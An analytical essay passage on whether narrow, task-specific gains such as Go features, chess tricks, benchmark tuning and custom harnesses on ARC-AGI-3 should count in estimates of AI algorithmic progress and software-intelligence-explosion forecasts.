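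A rise of 0.23 is far less than the 2.2 that a score of 90% on every benchmark would imply. But with $k$ at 0.168, it is equivalent to $e^{0.23/0.168}$, or 3.9 times the training computation. With steeper slopes of 3, it would be about 1.6 times. Pooling reduces the effect of benchmark-specific tuning, but an efficiency estimate can magnify what remains.

The mix of benchmarks also affects the estimate. The team says its set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would roughly double its weight.

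### The correction compared with the error ranges

The next table applies the same 42% to four published rates. As before, the share is borrowed from Go and is only an illustration.

| Estimate | Tasks | Published rate | With 42% of doublings removed | Published range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | ImageNet | doubles in 16 months | 28 months | none |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | ImageNet | doubles in 9 months | 16 months | 4 to 25 months |
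| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | language modelling | doubles in 8.4 months | 15 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 benchmarks | 6x a year | 2.8x a year | 1x to 50x a year |

The corrected rate lies well inside the published range in two of the three cases that have one, and just outside it in the third. A narrow share as large as KataGo's would therefore change the central figures a good deal without contradicting the estimates. Unlike ordinary uncertainty, this correction can only lower the estimated rate of general progress.

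An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, by a researcher who worked on some of these estimates, raises doubts that may matter more than the treatment of narrow gains. Published estimates of algorithmic progress in language models range from about 1.1x to 300x a year. The essayist's own guess is 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. One earlier model assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Another researcher has argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

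The essayist also doubts that the estimates measure algorithms. At 10x a year, algorithms would have improved about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which seems too much for two models with fairly similar designs. Part of the explanation may be that a few innovations help more as computation grows, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

Better data may explain much of the rest. These gains can be narrow, because developers now choose or generate data for the particular tasks they want a model to do well. Some of the data also comes from larger models. DistilBERT learned from a larger model, BERT, and kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training computation. The usual count leaves out the computation used to train BERT, just as it leaves out the computation used to build a chess endgame table.

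Developers may also optimise models for benchmarks in ways that don't help real users, which Epoch AI's essay calls being "bench maxxed". The essayist thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent. According to the essay, the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson both lowered their figures for software progress partly because of such optimisation. Some forecasts therefore include a discount for narrow gains, based on judgement.

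### Where chess could change the conclusion

Forecasters also use these estimates to ask whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson study this question in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The key quantity is $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research to date doubles.

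Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Every doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, but the next doubling needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the last. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

$$2^{1/r - 1}$$

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if $r$ is above 1, and more time if $r$ is below 1.

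The estimates of $r$ by field come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024).

| Field | $r$ | 90% interval | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | | 16% longer |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 6% shorter |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 18% shorter |
| Reinforcement learning (samples) | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 23% shorter |
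| SAT solving | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 39% shorter |

The answer depends on the field, because only chess has a central estimate below 1. Chess also has the best data, according to *Estimating Idea Production*, although even there the evidence that research effort drives progress is weak. The statistical link between the two is significant (p = 0.004), but the analysis can't rule out that progress also attracts more research.

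Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models when they estimate the pace of progress, because these models are the most likely basis for automated research and more data is available on them than on other AI fields. For $r$, they lead with the vision estimate and say that chess and the other three fields are less relevant to the cutting edge of AI. After adjusting for gains the estimates miss and for the fixed supply of chips, they settle on a range of about 0.5 to 2, which includes both the chess and the vision estimates.

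Their weighting is reasonable, but it puts less weight on chess, which is the most reliable estimate and the least favourable to an explosion. The effect on an average is small, since leaving out chess only raises the mean of the five values from 1.7 to 1.9. The table gives little support for the idea that returns are low in chess because game-specific tricks run out quickly, since SAT solvers are also specialised programs and have the highest returns of all.

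*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a single figure across fields. It takes software returns "on the order of 1.25" from the same study, naming vision and chess as examples. The model divides 0.4 by this number to get 0.32, which sets how fast software progress slows as software improves. With constant research spending, each doubling of efficiency then reduces the growth rate by about 20%. The chess estimate alone would give 0.48 and a reduction of about 29%. The modellers allow for roughly a factor of ten of uncertainty in this setting, so the chess value would still fall within their range.

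*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the estimates of $r$ for AI come from years in which computation grew quickly. Some of the gains that seem to come from research may have needed that growth, which would make the estimates too high. This problem is common to all these fields and may matter more than the choice between them.

### Language models and their harnesses

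Game-specific tricks have a close equivalent in language models. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single techniques applied after the main training often saved more than 5x in particular domains, and occasionally about 100x. Some of these techniques change the harness, the software that supplies a model's inputs, manages its memory and carries out its actions. A programmer can put as much knowledge of a game into a harness as into a chess evaluation function.

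ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games, is a clear example. The non-profit ARC Prize released it in March 2026, and the news site The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%. In a test with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness fails both of the tests used to identify narrow gains. It also contributed much more on the familiar game than any single Go-specific part contributed to KataGo.

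ARC Prize keeps task-specific harnesses off its official leaderboard and gives every model the same system prompt, so that the score reflects the model rather than the work of people who built software for one game. It counts both training on the public games and using a harness hand-configured by someone who knows those games as task-specific overfitting.

Other systems can go on a separate Community Leaderboard, which ARC Prize doesn't verify by default. *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, a forum copy of that list, includes an April 2026 entry that scored 95.3% using a harness with "maximum human intelligence" built in. Another harness, adapted to play the games and given memory and the ability to run code, scored 5.2%. The harness with more human intelligence built in scored higher, as one would expect, but both scores are self-reported on the public games, so they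 are weak evidence.

The official rule covers only knowledge that people openly build into a system. To catch less visible built-in knowledge, ARC Prize also tests on hidden games. It accepts a new score from an outside submission to ARC-AGI-3 only if the public and hidden results differ by no more than 15 percentage points. A system tuned to the public games should do much worse on the hidden ones. This is in effect a small test of transfer, but only to other games of the same kind.

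A harness can raise scores without game-specific knowledge. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the hidden games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by the model's maker to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

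Neither harness contains rules for a particular game, so the extra 37 points do not come from a game-specific trick. The adapter is narrow in another way, because it relies on one company's features. ARC Prize reports the two results separately and says they answer different questions.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued for these features in July. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

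TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, an efficiency multiplier of about 2 at fixed performance. But this is computation during play, while the estimates of algorithmic progress above count computation for training.

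Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did so. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and Astra's did not. When both models use that harness, the gap falls from 92 points to 55, so the change of harness accounts for about 40% of the apparent gain. If OpenAI's tripling also applies to the 7.8%, Sol would score about 23% with OpenAI's features, and the gap would be about 77 points.

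*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines benchmark scores into an index, and the scores it takes from outside sources generally weren't produced with the same harness for every model. Part of the measured improvement in models may therefore be improvement in the software around them.

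## Should narrow gains count toward the efficiency of AI in general?

A forecaster who wants a single rate of algorithmic progress for all of AI has to decide how to treat gains that work on only one task. Some writers would leave them out, some would count them, and some would report them separately. How much the choice matters depends partly on how the forecaster averages over tasks.

### A gain on one task out of twenty

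Suppose AI consists of 20 tasks that each take one unit of computation. A general method that halves the computation for every task reduces the total from 20 units to 10, a 2x gain.

Suppose a programmer finds a trick that cuts the computation for one of 20 tasks tenfold and does nothing for the other 19. The geometric mean of the 20 efficiency gains is $10^{1/20}$, or about 1.12x. If each task originally took one unit of computation, the total falls from 20 units to 19.1, a gain of only about 1.05x.

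The saving is larger if the task takes up more of the computation. If a share $w$ of all computation goes to one task, and a trick cuts that task's computation by a factor of $m$, the overall saving is

$$M_{total} = \frac{1}{(1 - w) + w/m}$$

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. When half of all computation goes to the one task, a 10x trick cuts total computation by a factor of 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even eliminating the task's computation would only cut the total by a factor of 2, because the other half remains.

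| Gain | Geometric mean of the 20 multipliers | Saving in total computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2x on all 20 tasks | 2x | 2x |
| 10x on one task | 1.12x | 1.05x |
| 10x on one task that takes half of all computation | 1.12x | 1.8x |
| 10x on each of 6 tasks | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| 10x on each of 12 tasks | 4.0x | 2.2x |

Across 20 tasks, twelve separate tricks together save more computation than the general method does. On a 21st task, the general method will probably help and the tricks will not.

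It helps to split each task's gain into two parts. In doublings, the multiplier on task $i$ is

$$\log_2 M_i = g + s_i$$

where $g$ is the gain that all tasks share and $s_i$ is the gain special to task $i$. If the general method and the trick arrive together, $g$ is 1, and $s_i$ is 3.3 for the lucky task and 0 for the rest. A benchmark on the lucky task would show 4.3 doublings, or 20x. Averaged over the 20 tasks, the gain is about 1.17 doublings, or 2.2x. Someone who wants to exclude narrow gains is asking for $g$, and someone who wants to include them is asking for $g$ plus the average of the $s_i$. A benchmark on one well-studied task overstates both.

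### Leaving narrow gains out

Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* uses the rate of algorithmic progress as one input in estimating when AI will be able to automate most labour. Most of the data on that rate in machine learning came from ImageNet. According to the essay, researchers can become more efficient on ImageNet by inventing learning algorithms that work on many tasks, or by developing methods that help only on ImageNet. Forecasters care more about the first kind of progress, but the benchmark measures both together, so the measured rate is too high as an estimate of general progress.

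One forecasting model already makes a correction of this sort, according to a commenter on the essay. It starts from the rate that OpenAI published for image recognition, about 1.7x a year, and halves the number of doublings per year, which gives about 1.3x, because today's progress might not carry over to far more advanced AI. Over ten years, 1.7x a year compounds to about 200x and 1.3x a year to about 14x. The cut of one half is a judgement, and it happens to be close to the 42% Go-specific share in KataGo's ablations.

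François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, has a more basic objection to narrow gains. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a task by building in their own knowledge or supplying more training data, without necessarily making it better at anything else. His example is an engineer who studies one puzzle from an IQ test, works out the solution and writes it as a program. The engineer could do the same for many other puzzles, but the program, which Chollet compares to the ink and paper of a written proof, solves only that one.

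Chollet makes the same complaint about famous game programs. He thinks that neither Deep Blue nor what its builders learned about making a chess program was useful beyond similar board games. OpenAI Five trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win. Chollet also wrote that, as far as he knew, AlphaZero had found no application outside board games. That was a fair point in 2019, but it has since weakened, because AlphaZero's successor MuZero has been applied to Atari games and video compression.

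Chollet proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge and experience it starts with. ARC Prize still cites the influence of prior knowledge and experience as the reason that skill at particular tasks is a poor guide to intelligence. Chollet says little about computation, but his argument applies easily to efficiency multipliers, because they leave out the human work behind a trick such as a king-safety term.

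Chollet also thinks that testing on more tasks doesn't solve the problem if the developers know all the tasks beforehand. In the example above, a 2x gain on all 20 tasks could come from one general method or from 20 separate tricks, and the average would be the same. He proposes testing on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

People who use AI may not care how a program got its skill. Epoch AI's essay says that a set of narrow programs could plausibly change the world drastically before any general system exists. A forecaster who excluded narrow gains would then miss some of the change that the essay is meant to predict. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence comes down to acquiring skills efficiently, although it accepts such efficiency as one sign of intelligence. Chollet grants that optimising for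 one task is perfectly valid for someone who wants only a chess-playing machine.

The argument for excluding narrow gains is that a forecast is mostly about tasks that nobody has automated yet. For those tasks, $s_i$ is zero until someone does the work, and a trick for ImageNet doesn't reduce the computation they will need. This seems right for forecasts of new capabilities, but it doesn't justify excluding narrow gains from estimates of the computation needed for tasks that AI already does. The forecaster also still has to decide which gains are narrow, and that decision can change the estimate considerably. For example, KataGo's Go-specific share drops from 42% to 20% if one training target no longer counts as Go-specific.

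### Counting them

Another commenter on the Epoch essay agrees that progress on a single task overstates general progress, but is unsure what to conclude. The commenter's impression is that a general method typically makes a problem feasible, and focused work on that problem then makes the solution economical. Go fits this pattern well. AlphaZero's method produced a superhuman program starting from random play, but only a few companies could afford to use it. KataGo's developer then combined general and Go-specific improvements and needed roughly 50 times less computation than Facebook's version of the method. An estimate that ignored this focused work would be about right on when the first superhuman program appeared, but wrong on when one became affordable.

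The commenter concedes that a forecaster would still care more about the general methods, because they are the "starting gun" for each task. But game-specific work can also come first, as it did in chess, where it made programs superhuman two decades before the general method arrived.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, make a much stronger case for narrow systems in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that a system with limited resources does better on a few tasks if it doesn't have to cover all the others. They rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no single algorithm is best for every possible problem, so an algorithm can do well on some problems only by making assumptions about them. They add that a network trained on several tasks at once can get worse at each of them when the tasks pull its parameters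 in different directions, a problem called negative transfer.

Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has a network and training designed for that one purpose. They doubt that an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry could match a program built only for proteins, unless it contained specialised parts of its own.

Goldfeder and colleagues also accept Sutton's argument that methods which scale with computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge. They reconcile it with the benefits of specialisation by separating domain knowledge from domain specialisation. As computation grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a good protein program, but the program will still gain from working only on proteins.

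AlphaZero contained little chess knowledge beyond the rules, but the copy that played chess did nothing else. A list of game-specific tricks would leave out the saving from that focus. Student of Games, a broader algorithm, was much weaker than AlphaZero at Go after a similar amount of training. But broader methods don't always perform worse. DreamerV3 beat specialised methods in several domains with one configuration.

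The theoretical argument from the No Free Lunch theorem is weaker than it looks, because the theorem averages over all possible problems, and most of those have no pattern to learn. The tasks people care about share a lot of structure, which is presumably why transformers, first used for translation, also work for chess. The paper acknowledges that training on several tasks can help when they share structure.

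Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have also disputed its premise that human intelligence is itself specialised. They argue that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The group answers that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny part of the possible problems. Both can be true, but for measuring efficiency, the limits matter more than what is possible in principle, because an efficiency multiplier only means something when computation is scarce.

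A more serious difficulty is that most game-specific tricks would get no credit under the group's proposed measure, which is how fast an AI learns new tasks. A table of perfect chess endings makes a chess program stronger but doesn't help it learn anything. AlphaZero's method, which produced a strong program for each of three games, would do well on this measure. So their paper makes a good case for building specialised systems and for counting methods that produce specialists quickly, but a poor one for adding every narrow saving to a general rate.

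They could answer that usefulness and progress toward their long-term goal are separate, since they hold that AI can be extremely useful without being general. A measure of usefulness would then have to include narrow gains, weighted by the importance of each task. They leave how to judge importance to other work. In the 20-task example, importance is the share $w$, which determines whether the same trick counts as a 1.05x or a 1.8x gain.

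### Keeping separate accounts

Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, measure progress on several dimensions rather than with one number. They list eight resources that an AI system can use: data, knowledge, software, hardware, human effort, computation, network facilities and time. They compare systems on performance and on as many of these resources as the published papers allow. A system is on the Pareto front if no other system is at least as good in every respect and better in one.

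One analysis compared DeepMind's Go programs on playing strength, computation and human input, with human input measured by the rating of the players whose games the program had learned from. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui was not on the Pareto front, because AlphaGo Zero played better, used less computation and learned from no human games. Only AlphaGo Zero and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol were on the front.

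If one looks at Go alone, AlphaZero is hardly progress at all. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues ask why people still saw it as a breakthrough, and reply, "The answer is generality." The AlphaGo programs played only Go, whereas AlphaZero could learn several games. Its main contribution is therefore one that a Go benchmark cannot measure.

Hernandez and Brown credited the same program with an 8x gain on Go. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 2018 chart includes computation during play as well as training, and AlphaZero's rating in it is partly estimated. But the chart is consistent with other reasons to doubt the 8x gain.

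The framework also suggests a way to put a price on narrowness. Let $C$ be the resources that go into developing a method once, and $C^j$ the resources needed to apply it to task $j$. After $n$ tasks, the average for each is

$$\frac{C}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} C^j$$

Reusing a method spreads the effort of developing it over more applications, so in the long run only the effort needed for each application matters. Early speech recognition systems, for example, needed hours of customisation for every user, and later ones did not. Hand-written Go features such as liberties need no extra work for the next game of Go, but developers may have to replace them to make the program play a different game.

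The next table uses invented numbers. A game-specific method takes 10 units of work to develop and another 10 to rebuild for each game. A general method takes 100 units to develop and 4 to apply.

| Number of games | Game-specific method, total | General method, total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 104 |
| 15 | 160 | 160 |
| 20 | 210 | 180 |
| 100 | 1,010 | 500 |

The general method wastes effort on a single game, but across a hundred games it takes half as much work as game-specific methods. On this view, a gain can be judged by how much work it takes to move it to the next task, without classifying it as narrow or general. This suits borderline cases such as KataGo's ownership target, which a chess programmer could not copy but could perhaps adapt.

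Generality is harder to measure, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues admit that nobody has settled how to do it. A measure that gives most of its weight to a few tasks doesn't capture generality, but if it weights all possible tasks equally, the No Free Lunch theorem implies that all methods perform equally well on average. The data on existing systems are also poor. Of the 20 Atari systems they examined, only three came with a full account of the knowledge built into them. Eleven had a partial account and six had none, although the knowledge was relevant in every case.

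Forecasters also object on practical grounds that a model of AI timelines needs one rate, not a chart with eight axes. The team answers that anyone with consistent preferences can combine the dimensions into a single figure, though people with different needs will combine them differently. Developers could also avoid defining generality by naming the tasks and reporting the resources needed to move to each. This is less ambitious than measuring general efficiency, but they could do it now.

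### What the estimate is for

Most of the disagreement disappears once the purpose of the estimate is clear. A company that wants a strong Go program should count every saving that applies to Go, including features that work nowhere else. For that company, KataGo's gain is the full 9.1x measured in the ablations, and leaving out the Go-specific part would give it a wrong estimate of its computing bill. It would have little use for an average over 20 tasks.

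Someone who wants to know how fast general capability is growing should measure $g$ on tasks that developers have not worked on. The 3.6x from KataGo's general methods is a better starting point for this than 9.1x, although even 3.6x may not hold in chess or language.

Whether to count narrow gains is less obvious in estimates of research productivity. Narrow gains are part of what researchers produce, so an estimate that excludes them but includes the hours spent finding them understates productivity. A study of chess programming can provide evidence of how quickly ideas become harder to find, even if no chess idea is useful anywhere else.

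Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, uses narrow programs as evidence about the rate of progress. Go, chess, poker and backgammon programs relied on different algorithms. Yet chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner level past Kasparov, backgammon programs took about two decades, and Go programs had also improved gradually. She argues that if narrow AI usually crosses the human range slowly, general AI probably will too, and that it isn't clear a more general method should progress faster than a narrow one.

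Grace acknowledges that the four games are similar enough that all of them could be exceptions, and that general AI might gain more from hardware than chess programs do. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points for each doubling of hardware at the time, and she estimates very roughly that doubling human brain size would be worth about 300. The 300-point estimate is weak evidence because it depends on a modest correlation between brain size and intelligence and on a guess about how much intelligence matters in chess. Eleven years later, the bigger gap in the argument is that language models have improved at many tasks at once, which the history of board games gave little reason to expect.

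If the worry is that AI systems will speed up AI research, only a few tasks matter, such as writing code and running experiments. A trick that worked only on those tasks would be narrow but would still matter a great deal, as would a trick for a task that takes half of all computation.

### When a language model writes the trick

All of this assumes that skilled people have to rebuild a game-specific trick for each new game. Since 2025, researchers have been getting language models to do it.

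In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), a team including Google DeepMind researchers gives a language model the rules of a game in plain English and some records of play. The model writes a Python program that lists the legal moves, works out the position after each move and recognises the end of the game. Monte Carlo tree search uses this program to look ahead. The language model also writes a rough evaluation function and, for games with hidden information, a function that guesses what the player can't see. The model only has to translate the rules into code, whereas MuZero had to learn a substitute for them from a huge number of games.

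The resulting programs played better than the same kind of language model choosing moves directly, and *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced this gain on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trains small language models to write such simulators. If the code is correct, tree search can use it without any training on the game.

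Other projects have a language model write the whole game-playing program. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025) describes a system that uses the results of play to repeatedly rewrite programs for Atari games, aiming to avoid the extensive practice that reinforcement learning needs. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) considers the same approach as a possible drop-in replacement for reinforcement learning algorithms and compares the sample efficiency of the two.

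The programs tend to contain the kind of knowledge that chess programmers used to write by hand. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) includes some of them. A Pong program adjusts its margin for error to the distance of the ball. A Breakout program looks for gaps in the rows of bricks so that the ball can reach the high ones, and a Space Invaders program takes into account that the player can have only one bullet in the air. The paper concludes that the language model often finds compact heuristics for the particular game instead of tidying the code in general ways.

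Each of these heuristics works in only one game, but the process that produced them works on many. Chollet gave credit to the engineer who can solve many puzzles, not to the program that solves one. By the same reasoning, the language model's ability to write such heuristics should count toward general efficiency, but the Pong heuristic itself should not. It also matters whether a person or the model writes the code. People supplied the knowledge in the handmade harness that helped a model on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game but not on an unfamiliar one. A model that wrote a good harness for an unfamiliar game by itself would have shown a general ability.

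It also matters whether the game is unfamiliar to the model. Pong is decades old, and a language model has probably read many programs that play it. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* partly avoids this problem by using a small army game, after checking that the models could not recall how its pieces move.

The total computation for the 20 tasks would fall if a language model could write a program for each one using little computation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model uses 0.2 units to write each program, and that each program cuts its task's computation from 1 unit to 0.1. The total falls from 20 units to 6, a saving of 3.3x. This saving consists entirely of narrow gains, but it would extend to a 21st task. If the programs work on only 12 of the 20 tasks, the model still uses 0.2 units on each of the other eight, so the total is 13.2 units and the saving is 1.5x.

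*AutoHarness* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, to write complete game-playing programs for 16 one-player text games, with at most 256 rounds of revision. Compared with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its high-reasoning setting, which chose each move itself, the programs did better on three games, worse on five and equally well on eight. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while the tests of GPT-5.2, with and without reasoning, cost about $640.

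Those tests came to 240 plays (10 plays of each game without reasoning and 5 with), so one play cost about $2.70 on average. The near-zero figure for the programs leaves out the cost of writing them. At a hypothetical $40 a game, a program would become cheaper than the general model after 15 plays. The general model would still be cheaper for someone who plays each game once. This is the same trade-off as in Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' formula.

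Two-player games are harder. According to *AutoHarness*, a program often has to search ahead during play to deal with an opponent, so the language model would also have to write a simulator of the game, which is difficult for text games.

The simulators are also hard to check. The usual check compares a simulator's predictions with the real game on randomly played moves. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* finds that a program can lose even when its simulator passes this check. If a rule comes up in one random position out of 1,000, a simulator that omits it is 99.9% accurate. But if that rule decides who wins, a good opponent will steer toward it, and the tree search will not account for it. A sensible test would therefore include games against strong opponents, and an efficiency multiplier for such programs should hold playing strength constant, as Hernandez and Brown did for Go,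 rather than accuracy on random moves.
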